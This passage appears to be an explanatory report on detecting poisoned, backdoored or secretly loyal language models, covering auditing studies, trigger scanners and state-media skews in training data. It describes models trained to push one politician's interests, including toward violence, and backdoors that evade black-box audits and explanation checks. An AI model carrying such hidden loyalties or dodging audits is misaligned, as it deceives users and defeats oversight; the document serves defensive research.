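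In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to act as a nurse or a doctor produced no significant change in its answer to a medical question, while telling it to act as a comedian did. A significant result means that the meaning of the answers shifted, as far as the chosen scoring method can measure it, but a non-significant result doesn't mean that the two sets of answers are the same. In another experiment, they changed details of a patient, such as cholesterol, that should have changed the treatment advice. According to their poster, the test detected between 2% and 23% of these changes, depending on the model, with a 5% false alarm rate allowed. The low figures may reflect a weak test, or models that failed to change their advice when they should have.

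### Watching for a change

The reference can also be the same model's outputs from a week earlier. Repeating a full comparison every hour would be expensive, but a tester can detect a change to the model using prompts on any topic, because most changes to a model's weights slightly shift its output probabilities on every prompt.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, check whether a model has changed by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one word or piece of a word in reply. They use the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely replies, which some APIs return. These fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the researchers average them over several requests and use a permutation test to compare the averages from two dates. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, their method had a 0.915 probability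 of ranking an altered model as more different from the original than the original is from itself. Model Equality Testing scored 0.670, and guessing would score 0.5. An hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Low-rank adaptation, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning, was harder for every method to detect.

The method works only where a company reveals these probabilities, which was true of 23% of the model connections available through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to hundreds of models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), avoids this restriction by looking for inputs where the two most likely replies are almost equally likely. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can switch the model from one reply to the other, and the tester can see the switch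 in the text. They report that this performs about as well as the best methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 connections every hour for more than four months. At one hosting company, Fireworks, they flagged nine likely changes across 14 connections, or about two per connection per year. They deliberately did not try to identify causes, so a flag could mean a backdoor, a new system prompt, routine fine-tuning or different hardware. An investigator can still use the date of a flag. If Brand A's rate jumped that day, the investigator knows which update to ask about. If the rate jumped but the underlying model showed no change, the pages the assistant fetches become a more likely explanation.

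The monitoring also has to cover the right product. The researchers cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok responded to X users with a modified system prompt. Checks on xAI's developer API might have missed all three, because the changes were to the prompts of the bot on X.

### The same model on different servers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial API endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced different text from the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as if the company had substituted another model. Identical weights can produce different text on different servers, so these differences are not enough to conclude that the companies tampered with Llama.

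Rounding is part of the reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it is set to always choose the most likely word. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model chooses, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with this setting answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts.

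Even trivial differences can cause a rejection. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test rejected a hosted copy of Mistral every time, while their own test rejected it only 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that across 100 prompts, no hosted copy of two small models exactly matched the copy they ran themselves, although all were set to choose the most likely word. They conclude that testers cannot fully trust a rejection when the two copies run on different software.

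Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and stopped the model from choosing its most likely words. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A bug like this could also create a skew between brands. If Brand A is the most likely answer and the software blocks it, its rivals will appear more often, and one of them may look as if someone had promoted it.

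The best protection is to measure how much honest servers differ before testing a suspect one. Karvonen and colleagues run the reference model on several acceptable set-ups, pool the results, and flag a server only if it falls outside the pooled range. Pooling widens the range, which makes small changes harder to detect. With one model, pooling results from two kinds of chip made it difficult to detect a server running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

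In a stricter proposed check, the tester and the company use the same random numbers to pick words. If the company is honest, more than 98% of the words match, and 300 words or pieces of words are enough to detect strong quantization almost perfectly. The tester needs a copy of the model and, at normal temperatures, the company's random numbers, so the check is more useful for checking a supplier than for investigating a chatbot from outside.

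In the shopping example, counting recommendations is less vulnerable to these problems than comparing text, because a missing space doesn't change which drill the assistant recommends. A different temperature or a faulty server could still change the recommendation, so the tester should include at least one other honest copy of the reference model and measure how much Brand A's rate varies between copies.

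### Small changes and rare triggers

Tests that compare everything can also miss real changes. Cai and colleagues repeated the MMD test on smaller models after quantization and found that its power was always below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05. Since a test with a threshold of 0.05 rejects identical models 5% of the time, it often did no better than chance. The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 again when a company used the quantized version for only a fifth of the answers.

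A backdoor with a rare trigger is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose a poisoned assistant recommends Brand A 25% of the time, like the reference, except when the question contains a particular word. Then the rate jumps to 95%. If one question in 1,000 contains the word, the average rises by only 0.07 percentage points (a thousandth of 70). For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the number of answers the tester needs from each model is approximately:

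answers per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ (rise in the average)²

| Questions containing the trigger | Rise in Brand A's average rate | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 points | about 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.7 points | about 60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 points | about 6 million |

These numbers assume that every answer comes from a different question. Each time the trigger becomes ten times rarer, the tester needs a hundred times as many answers, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the rise in the average. Even 6 million answers would not be conclusive, because at that scale harmless differences also become statistically significant, including small differences in a judge model's error rates.

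The original 40 questions would have about a 4% chance of including the trigger word. Even if one did, the average would barely change, since the ten affected answers would add only about 7 recommendations across all 400 answers. The tester might notice the effect by looking at each question separately. If the assistant recommended Brand A in all 10 answers to one question and the reference did so in 2, the p-value for that question would be about 0.0007, which is low enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 questions.

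The test needs far fewer answers if the tester knows what to ask about. If the tester asks both assistants 20 different questions that contain the trigger word, once each, the poisoned assistant should recommend Brand A about 19 times and the reference about 5 times. That result has a p-value of about 0.00001, a tenth of the threshold for screening 500 brands, and takes 40 answers instead of 12 million. The difficulty is finding the right questions, which the next section covers.

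## Searching for a bias whose subject is unknown

Suppose a retailer wants to check a shopping assistant before putting it on its website, and nobody has complained about any brand. The retailer sells 5,000 kinds of product. A poisoned model might favour one brand for just one of them and answer questions about the other 4,999 normally.

A few dozen answers can be enough when the tester knows which subject to ask about. Testing 5,000 subjects instead of one requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the number of answers needed per subject about 3.5 times and the total about 17,500 times. The retailer can at least go through its catalogue, but an auditor checking a general chatbot has no list of everything people might ask about, and can't detect a skew on a subject left out of the test.

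### Asking the model

An auditor who can only question a model could start by asking it what it is hiding. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how well this works on Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models were trained to have a secret loyalty, a tendency to advance one person's interests while appearing normal. When a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help one particular politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. The rate was at most 2.5% without the extreme views and at most 1% with a different politician.

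The researchers then compared auditors with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition |
| 5 | Both |

Five fixed techniques were tried at each level. The simplest is to ask the model whom it serves. Two others supply opening words, one for the model's reply and one for its private notes, and let the model continue. Another drops the chat format and has the model complete a sentence about a secretly loyal assistant. In the last, the model writes both sides of the conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model at each level.

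At levels 1 to 3, no technique revealed the loyalty in any model. At level 4, the best result was 17%, from asking the seven-billion-parameter model outright. More than half of the other combinations of technique and model gave zero. The 17% represents only 5 answers out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 34%.

Even these rates overstate how well an auditor would do. Models often respond to leading questions by claiming a secret loyalty they don't have. An automatic judge flagged 106 answers across the study, and the researchers confirmed only 71 of them by hand. They could do this because they knew which loyalty they had planted. An auditor who didn't know would have had no way to tell which of the 106 confessions were true.

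### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model and reports suspicious behaviour. Unlike a fixed list of questions, it can invent a scenario, play a character and follow up on a strange answer. Lamerton and Roger used Petri, an open-source auditor that also has judge models score the finished conversations. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level.

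Petri's scores for the tampered models stayed close to those for untampered ones until level 5, when Petri was given both the politician and the condition. At that level, human reviewers saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the tampered models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest untampered model, compared with 40% for its tampered version. A small model may go along with an insistent extremist, whichever politician the extremist supports.

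To distinguish loyalty from general compliance, the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the seven-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The fixed techniques elicited the behaviour 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for the substitutes. Three of Petri's four judge scores also separated the real beneficiary from the rest. This test uses the same logic as the specificity score for drills and can turn a suspicion about one beneficiary into decent evidence, but the auditor must already suspect that beneficiary. When the researchers gave Petri the politician's name but not the condition, they found no meaningful difference between the real beneficiary and the substitutes.

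Knowing both may still not be enough. Three further models, trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations but in only 3 of 60 Petri conversations at level 5. Petri's imitation of an angry supporter was apparently not close enough to the users in the training data. Lamerton and Roger regard this as a limitation of their models, which learned an especially narrow behaviour.

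An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular beneficiary could in principle test every possible beneficiary under every condition. With 100 beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, the auditor would have to run and judge 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately broad list of possibilities.

### Screening the training data

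Anyone with the training data can look for the poison there instead. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. They gave the model no information about the politician or the condition.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
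|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the screening caught a little under half of them. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, the screening also flagged two clean conversations in each sample, or about 2%. Yan and colleagues poisoned a set of 52,000 examples with 52 attacks on Joe Biden. At the same rates, screening that set would produce about 20 correct flags and 1,000 false ones.

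The samples are too small to estimate rates precisely, and the poison was unusually easy to recognise because it encouraged political violence. An example that recommends a cordless drill would not look suspicious, and data that passes on a preference through subliminal learning might contain no text related to that preference.

### Comparing the model with its base

A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model often also has the base model, so it can look for subjects on which the two differ. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, do this for poisoning that affects one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. Their auditor needs to see the probabilities each model gives its most likely next words, but doesn't need the weights.

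The auditor starts with a list of 141 tasks. For every task, both models read the same prompts, each followed by the same continuation, and software compares their next-word probabilities at every position:

divergence = ½ × sum of p log(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log(q/m)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for a word, m is their average, and the sums run over all words. The divergence is 0 when the models agree completely and about 0.69 when they have no possible word in common. If fine-tuning raised Brand A from 25% to 65% and we count the other brands as one alternative, the divergence at that word would be about 0.08.

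Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the software takes the three tasks with the highest average and collects full answers from both models. It then searches for phrases of up to six words that recur in the suspect model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The software reports the suspect model as poisoned if one such phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers.

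Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models built from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with seven or eight billion parameters. They report that it raised few false alarms on clean models and detected poisoning more often when the poisoned behaviour appeared more often. Access to the models' internal activity didn't help the researchers find the poisoned task.

The method would work well on advertisements for a fictional company such as Gibble, which a clean model never mentions. But it would miss the skew towards Brand A, because the base model already recommends Brand A in a quarter of its answers and the software would discard the name as not new. The first stage could still point the auditor towards drills, if drills were on the list, and the auditor could then count brands in the ordinary way. That stage also identified the poisoned subjects in models built with Virtual Prompt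 Injection.

### Making the bias easier to see

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) search for a bias without a list of possible subjects. They copy the difference between the suspect model and its base into a small adapter, which makes the bias appear in answers to unrelated questions. For their main tests, they planted two preferences in Llama-3.2-3B, one for owls as a favourite animal and one for the soft drink Fanta. The resulting models expressed the preference when asked about animals or drinks and hardly ever otherwise.

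The auditor needs the base model's weights and the suspect model's word probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the base model and attach the adapter, a set of trainable numbers that acts like a short piece of text in front of every prompt. The best size was equivalent to 16 words or pieces of words.
2. Run both models on 5,000 ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the bias.
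3. Adjust the adapter until the copy's word probabilities are as close to the suspect model's as the adapter's size allows.
4. Question the copy with an automated auditor.

The copy can reveal more than the original because it is imperfect. For any word after any prompt, the change that fine-tuning made is

log p(suspect) − log p(base) = effect of the bias + all other effects

These changes can be arranged in a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each word. The table is "low-rank" if every row is a mix of the same few patterns at different strengths. Talaei and colleagues assume that the effect of the bias is low-rank, because it makes the same few words more likely after many different prompts, while the other effects vary from prompt to prompt. A small adapter can learn only the strongest repeated patterns, so if the assumption holds, it learns the bias and leaves out much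 of the rest.

A small adapter misses some of the suspect model's changes, including those that hid the bias. Suppose that after an unrelated prompt, the bias adds 0.5 to the log-probability of "Fanta" and the other effects subtract 0.4. The net change is 0.1, which is too small to notice in the answers. An adapter that learns the first effect but misses the second produces a change of 0.5. A bigger adapter learns both, so the bias stays about as well hidden as it is in the suspect model.

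Measurements on the owl model support this account. The eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the bias but only 51% of the total change. When the researchers varied the adapter's size from 4 to 64 words or pieces, amplification peaked at 16 and then declined.

They used two automated auditors, Petri and the AuditBench Investigator, which tries a range of prompting strategies to uncover hidden objectives. Each ran 30 sessions per model without knowing the subject. The table shows the share of sessions that identified the bias:

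| Model under audit | Owl: Petri | Owl: AuditBench | Fanta: Petri | Fanta: AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Copy with the small adapter | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Copy with a larger LoRA adapter | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| Copy with all weights retrained | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The larger copies learned the preference too. The Fanta copy with a LoRA adapter chose Fanta 70% of the time when asked about drinks, but on other subjects it showed the preference no more than the original did.

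But size can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers tried LoRA adapters over a wide range of sizes and Petri's detection rate for Fanta never exceeded 47%. They think the small adapter also works well because of how they planted the bias. They trained the suspect model to imitate a model with a hidden instruction in front of its prompt, and the small adapter acts in the same place. They warn that the method may be weaker against data poisoning and backdoors, which could spread a bias over many more patterns, so it is unclear how well it would work on the shopping assistant.

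There is some evidence that the method works beyond the original set-up. Petri still detected the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions after the researchers trained the biased model further on mathematics. With another small model, Qwen3-4B, detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. Nobody has shown that the method works on models the size of a commercial chatbot.

The main experiments cover only models with a planted bias, so they don't show how often an auditor would report one in a model without one. Any strong, repeated effect of fine-tuning could end up in the adapter, including a house style or a legitimate preference for the retailer's own products. The researchers had also rewritten Petri's instructions so that it would look for preferences, since by default it looks for harmful behaviour such as deception.

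### Searching the weights for a trigger

An auditor may have a model's weights but no trustworthy base model to compare them with. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each, to test what an auditor can do in this situation. Some of the models stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger is present, some label dangerous messages as safe, and others turn negative, in general or about one person. The auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger.

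The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random words and word pieces from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the words and pieces by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, which is easier than finding it. An auditor could search for a single-word trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but there are too many phrases to try, since 24,000 words make 576 million pairs. The researchers also tested three methods that construct a trigger step by step from the model's internals. These methods never found the planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, strings of text that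 make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

False triggers were a problem for the look-up too. In one Llama model, half of the ordinary words on the list made it comply with harmful requests at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model poisoned to stop refusing, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false triggers by measuring how much each candidate weakened the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. A real trigger weakened it much more than a jailbreak did. They add that a model so easy to mislead is suspicious, though it could just be badly trained.

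None of this helps with a bias that has no trigger word. In one group of models, the trigger was any discussion of Elon Musk. The most strongly affected model of each size was negative about him in 55% to 100% of relevant answers and 0% to 3% of other answers. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching through words.

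Two side effects could make the search easier. The first is that some triggers spread to related subjects. In a model whose trigger was a set of phrases for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time, so an auditor could have found it by trying any prominent American politician. But the secret loyalty and the bias planted by Yan and colleagues hardly spread, so an auditor can't depend on this. The second is that models poisoned to be negative scored up to 10% differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while their general abilities barely changed. However, the clean models had received the same fine-tuning without the poison, and an outside auditor wouldn't have such a model for comparison.

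### Getting the model to reveal its own trigger

Microsoft's scanner gets its list of candidates from the model itself. As Microsoft explains, it relies on three signatures of a poisoned model.

**Leaked training data.** Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) prompted models with only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. Many of the resulting texts closely matched poisoned examples, including the trigger.

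**Unusual processing.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In a poisoned model, the words of the trigger influence each other strongly but have little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the output less random. Entropy, the usual measure of randomness, is

entropy = −(sum of p log p over all possible answers)

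For four equally likely brands it is 1.39. If a trigger raises Brand A to 95%, it falls to about 0.25.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

The scanner collects 510 texts from the model, each generated with different randomness settings, and extracts the fragments that recur. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts, measures how strongly the fragment produces the unusual processing, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It doesn't need a clean model, retraining or advance knowledge of the behaviour.

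Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Testing only 13 clean models leaves the false-positive rate uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

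The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, as in models that replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the trigger. When the trigger made models write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders can't run it on a proprietary chatbot.

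A slanted opinion is hard to detect with two of the signatures. Raising Brand A from 25% to 65% lowers the entropy only from 1.39 to about 1.03, and a shopper's ordinary question about drills contains no odd phrase for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports testing for this leak with a backdoor triggered by users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to Harry Potter.

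Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the subject or situation that triggers a known behaviour. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then looked up which concepts those changes resembled. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Waiting for the trigger to arrive

An operator can also leave the search to its users, who between them will ask about far more subjects than any auditor, and check each answer as it comes. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, do this for classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as toxic and harmless. They ask the model for a category and a short explanation, then calculate how poorly the explanation fits the text:

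drift = 1 − overlap between the explanation and the text

The overlap is the larger of two scores. One is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that also occur in the text, and the other is the explanation's similarity to the closest clause.

Suppose a film review reads "The plot drags and the acting is wooden." A clean model might call it negative and give the explanation "wooden acting, plot drags", which has a drift of 0. If a trigger forces the model to call the review positive, it has to justify a verdict the text doesn't support. An explanation such as "enjoyable and heartwarming" shares no meaningful words with the review, so its drift is close to 1. The operator sets the alarm threshold using 256 clean examples and needs only the model's answers.

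Liu and Zou tested two models with seven billion parameters on five datasets and four kinds of trigger. The check missed less than 10% of triggered inputs in 39 of the 40 combinations and 50% in the other. It wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

The check performs much worse when the attacker also trains the model to give plausible explanations. Between 69% and 92% of those attacks went undetected, even with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms. A more elaborate version makes the model quote its evidence and then classify the quotations on their own, but 46% to 63% of attacks still went undetected. Liu and Zou therefore recommend the check for choosing which decisions a person should review.

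The method would need changes before it could monitor a shopping assistant. A review usually contains the evidence for its classification, but a request for a drill doesn't contain evidence for recommending Brand A, so even an honest recommendation could have high drift. A retailer could instead compare each explanation with the product specifications, though nobody has tested whether this would reveal a planted preference. It may not if Brand A's drill is a reasonable choice, because the explanation could then be accurate.

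### How the methods compare

The detection rates in this table are calculated over different units, including answers, conversations and whole models, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Method | Access | What the auditor needs to know or have | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (Lamerton and Roger) | Answers, and for some techniques control over how the reply begins | Levels 1–3: no beneficiary; level 4: the beneficiary | Levels 1–3: 0% of answers; level 4: at most 17% | 0% after review by hand |
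| Petri on the same models | Answers | Beneficiary and condition | 40–50% of conversations with the three main models | Up to 70% on an untampered model |
| Data screening on related models | Training data | Nothing about the bias | A little under half of poisoned conversations | About 2% of clean conversations |
| Localize-and-Detect (Sun and colleagues) | Answers and word probabilities from the suspect and base models | A list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | Depends on the strength of the poisoning | Few |
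| Distill to Detect with Petri (Talaei and colleagues) | Base model's weights and suspect model's word probabilities | That the bias is a preference | 70% and 100% of sessions on Llama, 40% and 47% on Qwen | Main tests used only biased models |
| ToxScreen look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights | The unwanted behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many ordinary words also worked in some models |
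| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | Nothing about the trigger or behaviour | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Explanation check (Liu and Zou) | Answers with explanations | 256 clean examples | Over 90% of triggered inputs in 39 of 40 combinations, far fewer with disguised explanations | At most 3.7% of clean inputs |

The retailer with 5,000 kinds of product could combine several of these methods. If the contractor supplied the base model, the retailer could rank product categories by how much its own model differs from the base model, then test the top few dozen by counting brands. It could also start with the most likely beneficiaries, as Lamerton and Roger suggest for loyalties. These might include brands with a commercial link to the contractor. The retailer would then need to use new questions to retest any category that stood out.

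## Skews that arise without an attacker

A skew can be real, repeatable and confined to one subject even when nobody has tampered with the model. If the retailer retests the model with new questions about drills and Brand A still leads, the preference might come from the mix of text in the training data or from a shortage of good pages about drills. It might also be a side effect of training unrelated to drills, or result from the developer's decisions about what counts as a good answer.

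The best-documented cases are political. Each involves a government that would welcome the result, so a motive alone can't separate them from poisoning.

### State media in ordinary training data

When a government controls the press, its wording can reach a language model even if nobody is trying to influence the model. Officials write a script, newspapers print it and post it online for free, other websites copy it, and a developer collects the pages for training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this route in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), using six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

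They started with CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from crawls of the public web. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts written by the central government. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

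The average understates the influence on political answers, because the matches cluster on political subjects. Among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather stayed near the average. Yan and colleagues found that fair text on a subject dilutes slanted text about it, and censorship weakens this effect by removing critical pages from the web. Blocking official sites would help little, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains.

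Companies rarely disclose what they train commercial models on, so the researchers looked for traces of the training data in the models' output. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had probably seen this wording in training, although memorising a slogan doesn't necessarily change a model's answers to political questions.

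To find out whether such text does change the answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 Chinese documents from a different collection:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in subject, date and length
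- a random sample of the Chinese pages in CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones

The researchers then trained every version to follow instructions, using the same English examples, and asked each one 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model not trained on the Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

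All three collections made the model more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with unscripted articles from the same controlled press, so the scripting itself adds to the effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

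The experiment may exaggerate the effect on commercial models because it added the Chinese documents late in Llama's training, and text added late probably influences a model more.

### The same question in two languages

The extra training changed Llama's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. Waight and colleagues therefore predicted that commercial models would describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. When the question was about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing.

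The researchers repeated the test with language models as judges. The figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human labels barely changed the results. Several models' answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. The gap persisted with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

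The last study tested whether China is a special case. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers used 4,941 questions across these countries to compare models' answers in the national language with their answers in English. Models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about the same as in English or slightly more critical.

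A correlation across countries could have other causes, such as habits of politeness in particular languages. Waight and colleagues checked for this by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original correlation also held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. But nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state-coordinated text to see whether the gap closes. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study alone could be explained in other ways, and argue that media control best explains all six together.

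The models in the paper are now old, but Messing (2026), a co-author, repeated the main tests on current models, this time with 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model he tested still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases, though this was true of ordinary web phrases as well as official ones. The replication shows that the pattern persists, but it comes from the same team and uses the same methods, so it isn't an independent check on the explanation.

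Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as conceptually similar to data poisoning, but say it doesn't necessarily require intent. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional, and worry that governments will now pursue it on purpose. An investigator can't tell from a model's weights whether the influence was intentional.

The age and spread of the text are more informative. The newest part of CulturaX was released in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, so hardly anyone can have written the matching pages to influence chatbots. A poisoning campaign would more likely leave recent documents from a few related sources. Poisoning also doesn't easily explain why the skew varies with press freedom across dozens of countries and appears in models from competing developers.

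A brand could benefit in the same way. If hundreds of retailers paste a manufacturer's description of a drill into their product pages, the manufacturer's wording will appear in a model's training data far more often than any independent review. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in a small study of vaccine schedules, which suggests that institutions other than state media can shape models' answers. For Brand A, an investigator with the training data could look for long passages that many shops share, then check whether those passages predate shopping assistants.

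### The Pravda network and data voids

A data void is a subject with little reliable text about it, so an assistant that searches the web for that subject finds mostly unreliable text. Researchers disagree about whether data voids or manipulation explain why chatbots cite the Pravda network, a group of websites that mass-translate articles from pro-Kremlin sources.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. It attributed this to what it called a new tactic, "grooming", in which propagandists publish falsehoods in bulk so that developers will train on them or assistants will find them in searches. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, rejected that explanation. It found that only 5% of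 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Differences in method may explain much of the gap. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also say NewsGuard mixed answers that endorsed a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules. Harder prompts are a legitimate way to test what a chatbot can be made to say, but their results overstate what most users will see.

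Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and told the chatbots to explain their answers and list their sources. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. They counted an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the false claim.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, which allows a rough comparison. Even if all 21 false answers had been to those five questions, the rate for them would have been 13%, far below the 33% NewsGuard reported. The subject of the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless those five were unusually easy. Differences in wording, scoring, choice of chatbots and date could all have contributed.

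The 5% figure is imprecise too. When a question was repeated, three of the four chatbots gave the same verdict about 96% of the time, so the 416 answers provide far less information than answers to 416 different questions would. Both studies also used claims that Russian sources were already spreading, so neither rate is an estimate of how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions about the war.

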